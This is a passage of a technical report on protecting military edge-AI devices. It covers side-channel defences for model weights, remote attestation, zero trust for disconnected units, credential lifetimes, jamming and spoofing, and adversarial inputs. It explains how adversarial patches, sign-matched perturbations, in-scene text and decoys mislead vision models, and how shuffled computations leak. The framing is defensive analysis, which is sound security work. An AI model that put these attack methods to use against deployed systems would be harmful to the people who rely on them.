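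The simulations also used floating-point weights, whereas compressed models on small devices often use integers. Models with integer weights may be easier to attack, but Qaiss and colleagues leave that question open.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret value into random parts. To multiply a weight *w* by an input *x*, the chip picks a random number *r* and calculates

(*w* − *r*) × *x* + *r* × *x* = *w* × *x*

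Masking splits a weight *w* into random parts that add up to it. If *w* is 7, the parts might be 4 and 3 in one run and 2 and 5 in the next. Because each part changes at random, measuring either one alone reveals nothing about the 7. Masking is harder when the network has to act on the sum. A ReLU, the common step that turns negative numbers into zero, depends on whether the whole sum is negative, so the chip needs special circuits to determine this without combining the parts. Oesch and colleagues add that masking must also cover transfers to and from memory.

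Masking can greatly increase the chip area, time or energy a model needs. The masked design in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021; journal version 2022) multiplied the area-delay product by 4.7 to 5.4. This is the chip's area times the time it takes, so a circuit twice as large that takes two and a half times as long would score 5. The design showed no simple leakage over millions of power measurements. An earlier design, *BoMaNet* (2020), needed 5.9 times the chip area. Energy may matter more than area for a drone, and *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 5.5-fold energy overhead for another masked design. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers broke one of the more efficient masked designs through power leakage caused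 by heat.

Shuffling adds less overhead. The processor does its multiplications in a new random order each time, so an attacker who averages measurements from the same instant across many runs combines signals from different weights. Puškáč and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate that attacking a shuffled network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements.

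However, the program that creates the random order can leak it. The usual method picks each position by dividing a random number and keeping the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) explains that this operation has its own side channel. An attacker who learns the remainders can put the multiplications back in order and proceed as if they had never been shuffled.

*BlackJack* proposes shuffling in dedicated hardware, which does not help owners of existing chips. Puškáč and colleagues instead fixed the software by hiding the remainder behind a secret multiplier and replacing the division that leaks information with additions and subtractions. Compared with ordinary shuffling, this adds 4% to the running time of a layer with 100 neurons and 0.49% to that of a layer with 1,000. They tested it on a small network on a microcontroller, which does its multiplications one after another. A GPU does many at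 once, so the order matters much less and the method does not transfer easily.

### Protecting a chip already in service

Google's Edge TPU is a small accelerator with a fixed set of operations, so its owner can't add masking circuits or reorder its arithmetic. In *No TPU Left Behind* (2025, revised 2026), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues protect it through training instead. They train several interchangeable versions of each layer and pick one version of each at random for every input. A network with ten layers and three versions of each has 59,049 possible combinations.

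The chip cannot skip the versions it doesn't need. For image networks, it calculates all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero, so inference takes about 2.6 to 5.6 times as long. Giving an EfficientNet model three versions of its first two layers raised inference time from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds per image, while accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.1%.

Kurian and colleagues measured the benefit with a standard test that compares emissions from a fixed input with emissions from random ones. A score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. The first layer's score fell only from 155 to 152, because much of its leakage comes from the input, which the method does not hide.

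With eight versions trained to differ as much as possible, the leakage score for most of the second layer fell below the threshold of 4.5, although its peak stayed slightly above and the first layer still reached 42. That test used 20,000 measurements, and the score grows with the square root of the number of measurements. A score of 4.5 would become about 100 with ten million measurements, which is fewer than BarraCUDA sometimes needed. A score below the threshold in a short test is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe from a captor who has time to take many more measurements. The score also shows only whether something leaks, so a buyer would want to see an actual attempt to recover the weights.

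### Changing the weights without changing the answers

Oesch and colleagues discuss a seemingly less demanding idea, which the chipmaker NXP described in a 2024 patent application. A device could rewrite its weights at every start-up, or even before every input, without changing the network's answers. The attacker would then be averaging measurements of weights that keep changing.

For example, a device might run a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two neurons that each end in a ReLU. The device can swap the neurons and multiply each one's incoming weights by a positive number, as long as it divides the outgoing weight by the same number. Here it multiplies the incoming weights of the original first neuron by 3 and those of the original second neuron by 4.

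| | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ReLU(2*a* − *b*) | ReLU(*a* + *b*) | 3 × first + 8 × second |
| After | ReLU(4*a* + 4*b*) | ReLU(6*a* − 3*b*) | 2 × first + 1 × second |

For *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the original neurons give 5 and 4, and the output is 15 + 32 = 47. The rewritten neurons give 16 and 15, and the output is 32 + 15 = 47. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, one neuron in each version gives zero, and both outputs are 40. The outputs match even though all six weights have changed, because multiplying a number by a positive factor before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards. A negative factor would turn some zeros into positive numbers, and the outputs would no longer match.

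The same property means that the method cannot stop an attacker from copying the model by querying it. The attacker can train an imitation on the device's answers, which are 47 and 40 whichever version is running. Images crafted to cause errors in one version also cause errors in the other. A captor who extracts one complete version has a working model, even if the device has since switched to another.

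The method also gives limited protection against measurement. Positive scaling doesn't change which weights are negative or how many neurons are active, so some of the pattern remains. If the device rewrites its weights only at start-up, a captor can keep measuring the same weights for as long as it stays on. At 30 images a second, collecting 100,000 measurements, the lower average in *Kraken*, takes under an hour. Rewriting the weights before every input prevents this but uses more computation and storage. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method adds any protection beyond masking and shuffling.

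The method also suits only some models. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, and with these, scaling the weights changes the output. Rounding in compressed models can change it too. Even where the method works, each rewrite changes the hash of the weights in memory, so a device can no longer check them against one approved value and would have to check the original file and the program that rewrites it instead.

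## Proving identity and granting access without a network

A vehicle that holds a drone's storage key should release the key only if the drone is the right one, runs the right software and is under friendly control. Remote attestation can establish the first two conditions. The drone signs a report on its own hardware and software, and another machine compares the report with what the owner approved. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general scheme, defining roles and messages but leaving the exact protocol to others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, issued it as RFC 9334.

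### Who checks whom

RATS has three main roles. The attester is the device being checked, and it produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state. The verifier judges that evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what the device may do. The verifier also needs a manufacturer to vouch that the device's signing key sits in protected hardware, and it needs whoever releases the software to supply the hashes of approved versions.

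Suppose a drone at a forward base needs the key to its target-recognition model, and a field server there acts as both verifier and relying party.

1. The server sends the drone a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected component on the drone, such as a TPM, signs the nonce together with the hashes that measured boot recorded.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to a drone on its list, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the hashes match approved software.
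4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model key so that only the drone's protected environment can open it, and sends it over.

The nonce prevents malware from replaying evidence that the drone signed before the infection. The encryption in the last step blocks another attack, in which an infected drone passes the server's challenge to a healthy one and returns the healthy drone's answer. The encryption works only if the signed evidence includes a public key that belongs to the protected environment.

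Birkholz and colleagues describe how, after a successful check, a service can release either a model or the key to an encrypted model already stored on the device. Only releasing the key is realistic on a weak link, because a four-gigabyte model would take about 39 days to send over a 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio, whereas a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second. Oesch and colleagues consider this kind of gatekeeping the most useful function of a TEE for edge AI.

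If the verifier is somewhere else, the army has to choose when to contact it. In the RATS passport model, the drone gets a signed result before launch and shows it to any vehicle it meets. In the background-check model, the vehicle forwards the drone's evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer, so the check fails if someone is jamming the link. The passport model is therefore better for a force that expects to lose contact, although the result gets older throughout the flight. An army could also put a verifier in every vehicle, but each verifier would need a current list of approved hashes, and anyone who captured and opened one would learn which software versions the army still accepts.

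### What a passing check leaves out

A measurement records the drone's state at one moment, and that state can change before or after the drone signs. The nonce shows only when the drone signed, not when it took the measurements. If a drone starts up on Monday and answers a challenge on Thursday, the server receives a fresh signature over Monday's hashes, which would not reveal malware that got in through a software flaw on Tuesday. Restarting the drone before each check shortens the gap between measuring and signing. Restarting is easy at a launch site but dangerous in the air.

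The check also covers only the components that were measured. Oesch and colleagues warn that measuring the CPU gives no information about the accelerator attached to it. RATS addresses this by treating such a machine as a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead part collects it and passes it on. This works only if the accelerator can measure its own firmware and sign the result. If it can't, the verifier should record the accelerator as unchecked, because an overall "pass" would hide the gap.

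A captured drone with unmodified software still passes attestation, because attestation shows what a device is running, not who is holding it. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes further attacks possible, which is one reason for an owner to approve individual devices instead of every device from a trusted manufacturer. The army can remove a lost drone from its list of approved devices, but only after someone notices the loss. A captor who extracts the drone's signing key can use a laptop to produce valid attestation evidence even after the drone is destroyed. The TEE.fail attack obtained a key of this kind from an Intel server.

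Even a complete and accurate attestation report doesn't show that the model will behave well. Oesch and colleagues point out that attestation and monitoring can't cover untested inputs or guarantee future behaviour.

### Zero trust and the server it depends on

Many older networks had strong defenses at the perimeter but few checks inside, so an attacker with one stolen laptop could reach almost everything. Zero trust is a security model that checks every access request and doesn't trust a request more because it comes from inside the network. When a technician's laptop requests a drone's flight logs, an enforcement point holds the request while a decision service checks the technician's identity, the laptop's latest attestation result and the label on the data. The technician might be given access to the logs but not to the model's weights.

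Zero trust should suit a force that loses equipment to the enemy, since a captured radio no longer gives access to the whole network. But every access decision needs an answer from a server. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a design proposal for disconnected military sensors, finds that standard zero-trust guidance assumes at least a degraded connection to the identity service. When the link fails altogether, a device can refuse every request or act on an earlier decision. Refusing may end the mission, while relying on an earlier decision brings back some of the unexamined trust that the model was supposed to remove.

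DoD's own plans show this dependence on a network. Mitchell (2026) reports in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's network, sought a supplier in November 2026 to prototype a new identity service. DISA wants the service hosted in the cloud and blames part of the present system for "severe latency", a complaint that concerns users who have a network.

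### DoD's 2027 deadline

DoD has set itself a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, to reach "target level", its minimum standard for zero trust (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026*, 2025). It has a separate timetable for operational technology, the equipment that monitors or controls physical systems such as pumps and power supplies.

| Systems | Outcomes for target level | Due by end of fiscal | Extra outcomes for advanced level | Due by end of fiscal |
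|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology on unclassified and secret networks | 91 | 2027 | 61 | 2032 |
| Operational technology | 84 | 2030 (provisional) | 21 | 2033 (provisional) |
| Weapon systems | No public number as of December 2025 | Not set | No public number | Not set |

Progress towards the first deadline looked slow in early 2025. Lopez (2025) reported in *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* that DoD's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities. Colonel Gary Kipe of the department's zero-trust office named identity management as one of two areas that needed progress soon. GAO found that four of DoD's major business IT programmes had no plan to meet the deadline.

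The deadline still stood in November 2026, but DISA was then only collecting proposals for the new identity service, which it has to deliver by September 2027. It seems doubtful that the whole department will be using the service by the deadline. Even meeting the deadline wouldn't finish the work. Bernstein (2026) writes in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* that experts described zero trust as a moving target after a reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform.

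Zero-trust guidance for weapons has come later than guidance for offices. In April 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the zero-trust office had not finished the policies for operational technology and weapon systems that a law for fiscal 2022 required. DoD published its operational-technology guidance that November. A month later, Resnick (2025) promised the weapon-system guidance "soon" in the slides *Zero Trust Sprint Update*. Bernstein (2026) reported in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that by December 2026 defence leaders were turning their attention to weapons and older hardware. An armed drone is a weapon system, and a sensor tower may well count as operational technology, so DoD could meet its 2027 deadline without changing much about the edge AI it has in the field.

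For tactical networks, *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* cites an Army list of 58 zero-trust capabilities. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, has described a simpler principle (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). He would let a corps commander accept risks with data inside the corps' own area, but would send anything returning to SIPRNet, the secret-level network, through a security checkpoint. This suits a unit that has lost its link, because it can make its own access decisions without exposing everyone else. Stanton also warned that commands will struggle to run such a system without trained operators, and a small unit in the field is even less likely to have one to spare.

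### Permissions issued in advance

A disconnected unit has to rely on access decisions made earlier or by someone nearby. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust, AI, and Cyber Defense in Federal Environments* summarises a federal roundtable whose participants wanted security that works when cut off from central infrastructure, but also called identity one of the most complex parts of zero trust. There are several substitutes for networked checks, but each depends on something an enemy may be able to undermine.

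| Substitute | How it works without a link | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cached credentials | The device checks requests against a stored copy of earlier approvals | The copy is intact, and nobody on it has since lost the right to access |
| Short-lived certificates | An issuer signs a statement of who the holder is and when it expires, and any peer can check it | The peer's clock is right, and only the holder has the matching private key |
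| Local identity server | A vehicle or field server issues and withdraws credentials for its own unit | The enemy has not captured or altered the server |
| Peers that vouch for each other | Several nearby devices confirm that another is still genuine | The enemy controls too few of them to meet the required number |
| Logs reconciled on reconnection | Devices record each decision, and headquarters reviews it later | The logs survive, and the army can tolerate finding some misuse late |

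Short-lived certificates reduce the need for revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires. In *Disconnected but resilient*, Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), two specialists at Google's cloud division, envision a system that could revoke a misbehaving AI agent's credentials "instantly". Revocation would be instant only for machines that receive the notice. Devices on a local radio network can pass a signed revocation to one another without reaching headquarters. If any drone can revoke any other's credentials, one captured drone can lock out the whole unit, so only a leader's device or several devices acting together should be able to sign revocations.

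A local identity server is the most capable substitute, but also the most valuable thing to capture. To limit the damage from a capture, headquarters might authorise the server to issue credentials only to the unit's 40 devices, for no more than 12 hours each, and let that authority lapse after ten days. Someone who captured the server could then create false identities for ten days at most, and Stanton's checkpoint would help keep those identities from reaching the wider network.

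Peer vouching needs no special server, but it works badly once the enemy holds several devices. If the rule requires two peers, three captured drones can keep renewing one another's standing indefinitely. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* proposes a minimum number of peers, checks for unusual behaviour, and a record for later audit. An army could also require at least one voucher from a device that headquarters has recently approved, which would eventually stop a closed group of captured drones. The paper rates assurance as high for the first 24 hours without contact, moderate until 72 hours, and basic after that. With peer vouching, it stays high for 48 hours and moderate from then on. These ratings are design judgements, since nobody has built or tested the system.

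Vouching also takes up radio time. A quantum-resistant signature of the type the proposal recommends for drones is 3,309 bytes long, compared with 64 for a common current type. Sending three vouchers would take more than eight seconds on a 9.6-kilobit-per-second radio, and an enemy could locate the senders while they transmitted. Short authentication codes based on a shared secret key take much less time to send, but anyone who captures the key can forge them.

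Logs can't stop misuse, but headquarters can use them to find what to repair. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so a change in the middle breaks the chain. A captor can still cut off the end of the log without detection unless the device regularly gave its latest hash to a peer. Reconciliation also takes time. The proposal estimates runtime storage at about 1.8 megabytes a day. If all of that were log data, three days' worth would take 75 minutes to send over the same slow radio. A unit that has just regained contact should therefore send the record of key releases and access decisions first.

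### Keeping time when satellites fail

Enforcing a credential's expiry date depends on an accurate clock. Many field devices set their clocks from navigation satellites, whose signals can be jammed. Losing those signals for several days hardly affects a credential that lasts for hours, because an ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by only 1.7 seconds after a day and 17 seconds after ten days.

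False satellite time is worse than no satellite time. If an enemy sets a vehicle's clock back two days, the vehicle may accept a captured drone's expired certificate, and if the enemy sets the clock forward, the vehicle rejects every genuine drone. A device should refuse a time correction larger than its clock's drift could explain, such as a jump of an hour, unless an operator or several peers confirm it.

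Time limits on access also depend on which device's clock enforces them. A certificate expires by the clock of the device that checks it, so changing the time on a captured drone doesn't extend its certificate. But a device that is supposed to reduce its own powers over time uses its own clock, which a captor can physically access. *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* relies on this kind of self-restriction and states that a physical attacker can bypass it unless protected hardware keeps the time. Many TEEs lack such hardware and, as Birkholz and colleagues explain, have to use a clock outside their own boundary, which they can't trust.

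A protected counter that only goes up can help detect a clock that has gone backwards, but it counts events rather than hours, so it does not advance while the device is off. The proposal also covers a clock that restarts at 1 January 1970 after its battery dies. The device compares the date with the mission's start time and treats anything earlier as tampering. This check would miss a clock set back to one hour after the mission started, so the device should also save the latest time it has seen in protected storage.

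Two devices in direct contact can use nonces, without clocks, to check that each holds its private key now, but not whether its credential has expired. RATS describes another method: a central source broadcasts a new identifier at intervals, and devices include the latest one in their evidence. A jammer can defeat this by blocking the broadcasts, which leaves a device stuck in an earlier period. If the broadcasts are delayed instead, a verifier may accept evidence that a device signed before an attacker took it over.

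### Twelve hours, three days or ten days

How long should a credential last? Suppose an army issues every device a credential at hour 0. The enemy captures a drone at hour 10 and can use its private key at once. Elsewhere, a patrol loses contact just after hour 0 and stays out of contact for 80 hours. If the credential lasts *L* hours, then

captor's time = *L* − 10

patrol's lockout = 80 − *L*, or zero if *L* is more than 80

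| Lifetime | Captor's time if no peer learns of the loss | Captor's time if peers learn six hours after capture | Patrol's lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 68 hours |
| 72 hours | 62 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 240 hours | 230 hours | 6 hours | None |

The 72-hour credential fails in both cases. A captor can use it for two and a half days, and it still locks out the patrol before the 80 hours are over.

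A long-lived credential is much safer if peers learn quickly that a drone has been lost. If every peer hears within six hours, the captor gains no more from a 240-hour credential than from a 72-hour one. But peers under jamming are the least likely to hear, and they may also be the closest to the captured drone. The second column still applies to them, so an army shouldn't rely on a revocation system it has tested only on a good network to justify a 240-hour credential.

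The patrol's figures are optimistic because they hold only if it renewed its credential just before losing contact. If devices renew a 72-hour credential once a day, the patrol might have only 48 hours left when the link fails, and would be locked out for 32 hours instead of eight. To cover an outage of *D* hours with renewals every *R* hours, a credential must last at least *D* + *R* hours, which here is 80 + 24, or 104.

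A 12-hour credential is probably right for a drone that flies two-hour sorties, since the crew can renew it at the launch site between flights. A patrol does better with several credentials that last for different times depending on what they allow. It might use a 240-hour credential to identify itself and report its position, a 72-hour one to receive maps and orders, and a 12-hour one to obtain model keys or give orders to other machines. Someone who captured the patrol's radio at hour 10 would have two hours to obtain a model key. After 80 hours, the patrol could still identify itself and report its position, but it would need a local identity server or a voice check to do anything more.

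None of these lifetimes protects the model and other data already stored on the captured drone.

### What an unverified device may still do

The strictest policy is to allow nothing. An Air Force plan described in Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Establishes Zero Trust Portfolio Management Office* requires anything that fails a control to shut down or isolate itself. This rule is reasonable for an office laptop, whose user can borrow another. At DefenseScoop's conference, Resnick argued against applying it everywhere, saying that shutting down water or power controls in response to an attack amounts to "a denial of service on yourself".

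A device that fails a check should be treated differently from one that can't be checked. Wrong hashes are evidence that a device has changed, so cutting it off is usually right. Losing contact with the verifier isn't evidence either way, and if that also triggers a shutdown, anyone with a jammer can switch off the fleet. RATS includes a watchdog that restarts a device when fresh attestation results stop arriving, which is a good defence against malware that blocks updates. But if a drone is jammed and its verifier is at headquarters, the same watchdog would restart the drone's computer in mid-air.

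*Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* proposes reducing a device's permissions in steps as the time since its last successful check grows. For the first 24 hours, the device keeps every permission its commanders approved in advance. It then stops recommending engagements but continues to sense, classify and report. After 48 hours it may only sense passively and report its status, and after 72 hours it may only preserve itself and send a beacon.

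The proposal's own scenarios show that the steps are hard to choose. Its drone swarm flies for 8 to 12 hours, so it would land before the first reduction. Its ground sensors are meant to work for 30 days with a rarely available link, but under the default schedule they would stop doing their job on the fourth day unless a check got through. The proposal lets commanders change the thresholds for each mission, which helps, but elapsed time is still a crude measure of whether an enemy has the device.

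A useful way to decide which permissions an unverified drone should keep is to compare what a captor would gain from each one with what the owner would lose by withdrawing it. The drone should still be allowed to fly home, land safely and encrypt its logs, because these abilities give a captor very little and blocking them could destroy a healthy aircraft. It should first lose permission to receive new keys or other units' positions and to command other machines, since these would help a captor a great deal.

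Reports from an unverified sensor are harder to judge, because a warning of approaching tanks might save a unit or draw it into an ambush. Other devices can pass the warning on, clearly labelled as unverified, and commanders can require a second source before anyone fires in response. Commanders also need a way to readmit a patrol whose credentials have expired. An operator could question the patrol by voice, restore limited access for six hours and log the decision. The patrol should memorise the answers, because a captor would find any stored on the radio.

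## Jamming, spoofing and deceptive sensor inputs

An enemy can defeat a drone without touching it by interfering with its radio signals or with what its sensors pick up. Both attacks need only A1 access, the lowest level on the Oak Ridge scale, and work even if the device's chip, keys and model are intact.

### Four attacks on a signal

Jamming means transmitting so strongly on a frequency that a receiver can't pick out the intended signal. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. In a replay attack, the enemy records a genuine signal and sends it again later. Interception is listening to traffic meant for someone else. Each of these attacks compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability.

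| Attack | What it damages | What encryption and authentication do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Availability | Very little, because the message never arrives |
| Spoofing | Integrity | Authentication exposes a false message |
| Replay | Integrity | A counter or nonce inside the authenticated message exposes the repeat |
| Interception | Confidentiality | Encryption hides the content but not the transmission |

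Jamming is mostly a contest of power. In open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at the drone's receiver

jamming / signal = (jammer's power / operator's power) × (operator's distance / jammer's distance)²

If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jamming arrives 400 times stronger than the commands. A jammer beside a likely target therefore has its greatest advantage in the last moments of an attack. A radio can reduce this advantage by hopping among 100 channels in an order that only holders of a secret key can predict, which forces the jammer to spread its power over all of them. The jamming is then 4 times stronger than the commands, which may still be too much for the link.

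Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the satellites are so far away. A one-watt jammer 10 kilometres from a GPS receiver, with a clear line of sight, produces a signal at the receiver more than 10,000 times stronger than the satellites' signals. Military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals that an enemy can't forge, but the enemy can still record and rebroadcast them without the key. A receiver that locks on to the rebroadcast calculates the position of the enemy's antenna instead of its own, and may also get the wrong time.

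Encryption doesn't hide a transmitter's location. Two listening stations can each measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. A one-degree error in direction shifts a line by about 175 metres at 10 kilometres, which is still close enough to send a drone to look. Only radio silence prevents this, though short bursts and directional antennas make it harder.

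### How jamming moved work onto the drone

Ukraine offers the clearest evidence that drones take on more functions themselves when they lose their links. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, two electronic-warfare "domes" over Kyiv block attack drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still strike the city. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that these drones can compare the ground below with stored pictures. That account also relies on Beskrestnov, but Ukrainian officials described similar terrain images on the captured Molniya modules.

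Russia struck Kyiv again with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia began developing the technology in 2023 and that some designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Jamming is only one layer of the city's defence. At an electronic-warfare post near the Belarusian border, Laichter and Moroziuk heard a jet-powered drone approach and then crash after the air force intercepted it (*Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, 2026).

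Onboard guidance was first used for a narrow task. Breaking Defense (2025) described systems that took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, where a jammer at the target is strongest. Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024, only about 10,000 were known to have AI guidance. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported that AI was still used mostly for specific tasks such as this one.

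Even limited autonomy can make drones much more effective. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for one success falls from nearly seven to between one and two. CSIS adds that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius". The figures are therefore good evidence that the drones get past jamming, but weaker evidence that a model can pick the right vehicle in a crowded street.

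Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Kateryna Bondar describes a drone that trails 40 to 50 kilometres of fibre and has a better connection than radio provides. The cable is heavy and limits range, but it emits no radio signal and lets a person keep control until the end of the flight, so it may protect a short-range attack better than an onboard AI model would.

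The 2026 Iran war has spread the same problem beyond Ukraine. LKZ's *GPS-Störungen* (2026) describes the use of satellite navigation data to deceive enemies there, which affects ship crews and pilots. According to a Pentagon document from November, Iran had expanded its electronic-warfare capabilities, including GPS jamming. International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing, With U.S. Forces Facing 'Jamming'* (2026) reported that US forces faced jamming in the Strait of Hormuz.

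### Fooling a model that works correctly

A drone that stops using signals from satellites and operators depends more on its camera, and an enemy can control part of what the camera sees. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) points out that an attacker can distort a model's results through its inputs without compromising the model. The signature on the weights is still valid, the start-up measurements still match and the processor still computes correctly, but the model is applying what it learned to a scene that someone arranged to mislead it.

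An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer, often by changes too small for a person to notice. A simple model that multiplies each number in an image by a weight and adds up the results shows why small changes can work. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If someone changes each by a tiny random amount, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the total grows only with the square root of 150,528, which is about 388. If an attacker instead matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects all add up, and the change in the total grows with 150,528. For weights of equal size, the attacker's pattern shifts the total about 388 times as much as random noise of the same strength. Deep networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way.

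An attacker without access to the device can't set individual pixels in its images, so a deceptive pattern must still work after it is printed and captured by the camera from a distance. A common example is the adversarial patch, a printed design that makes a model miss or misidentify the object it is attached to. A stolen copy of the model makes patches much easier to design. Some newer models also read text, so attackers can try to mislead them with words placed in the scene. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing attacks on models that guide physical actions, includes attacks of this kind.

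Cruder deception requires no knowledge of the model. An enemy can set up false targets as decoys, camouflage real ones, shine a light into the lens, or feed false readings into a sensor's data link. CSIS reports that AI software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, so a model isn't always easier to deceive than a person. But people and models make different mistakes, and an enemy who knows that a model is choosing the targets can design decoys to fool it.

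### From the laboratory to the road

Much of the evidence on physical attacks comes from traffic signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a model would read it as a speed limit sign. In stationary tests from up to 40 feet away, the attack always worked. They also filmed the sign from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles an hour, and the attack worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the model's weights, and the model only had to classify the sign, not find it in a wider scene.

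Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems in cars on sale. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't work on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier work had suggested.

Part of the explanation is that these cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. Suppose a pattern hides a sign in 85% of frames, and the car takes 30 frames to drive past. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all 30 would be 0.85^30, or less than 1%. Memory makes a false sign more effective, because it needs to fool the car only once. A fake that works in just 5% of frames would succeed at least once in 30 about 79% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the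 real odds are less extreme, but the success rate per frame is still a poor guide to how often an attack fools the whole system. A drone that kept every detected target in memory would similarly be harder to hide from but more vulnerable to decoys.

Distance makes small patterns much less useful against aircraft. A camera that is 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree view has about 3.3 pixels per metre at 500 metres. A one-metre patch would span about three pixels, too few for any fine design, while a six-metre decoy truck would span 20. At 50 metres the patch would span 33 pixels and might work, but it would have little time to affect a fast drone. Large shapes, paint schemes and decoys should therefore keep more of their laboratory effectiveness in the field than fine printed patterns, unless the drone has a zoom lens.

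None of these tests involved a weapon or an opponent who was jamming at the same time. DARPA's *SABER* programme page calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. A low attack success rate on a test road shouldn't reassure a buyer much either. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, argues that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present.

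### Defences and what they cost

Checking one sensor against another is the most natural defence. A painted plywood tank might fool a camera, but a thermal sensor can show that it has no warm engine. If an enemy could fool each sensor 20% of the time, and the failures were independent, both would fail only 4% of the time. An enemy who puts a heater in the plywood tank can fool both sensors at once, which makes the failures much less independent, so both would fail more than 4% of the time.

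The designer also has to decide what the drone does when its two sensors disagree. If it acts only when both report a target, the enemy can hide a tank by defeating either sensor. If it acts when either reports a target, the enemy can create a false target by fooling just one. The first rule is safer for bystanders when the drone is armed, while a system that only warns of approaching vehicles might reasonably use the second.

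Vehicles can also check their sensor data against one another's. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested a method for detecting false data in shared perception. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating honest from false reports, the method scored between about 0.80 and 0.99, depending on the attack. At the lower end, it would miss many false reports or wrongly flag many honest vehicles. The comparison also needs a working radio link, which a jammer can block.

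Navigation without satellites usually starts with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. No outside signal can jam them, but their errors build up. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of

½ × *a* × *t*²

after *t* seconds. An error of a thousandth of the Earth's gravity puts a drone 18 metres off after a minute and about 1.8 kilometres off after ten. Matching the camera's view to stored images can correct the drift, but not reliably over open water, in fog or after heavy snow. Inertial sensors can also expose crude spoofing, since a satellite position that suddenly jumps a kilometre must be false. They won't expose a false position that moves away no faster than their own error grows.

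Ground vehicles have more landmarks and can stop to look. *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* (Inside GNSS) reports that after four years of Army and Marine Corps experiments, DARPA considers its RACER software ready to drive off-road vehicles at speed without GPS or detailed maps. Jamming GPS is therefore no longer an easy way to stop such a vehicle, but deceiving its cameras and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, becomes more valuable to an attacker.

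Developers can make the model itself harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images with the correct labels to the training data. Sen and Dasgupta warn that such methods often make training more complex, enlarge the model or slow its answers, all of which are drawbacks on a small drone. The protection is also partial. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, the best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) was right about 74% of the time under a strong attack, while ordinary models score close to 100% on unaltered images. Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee, but only for changes below a set size, which a patch or a coat of paint can far exceed in part of an image.

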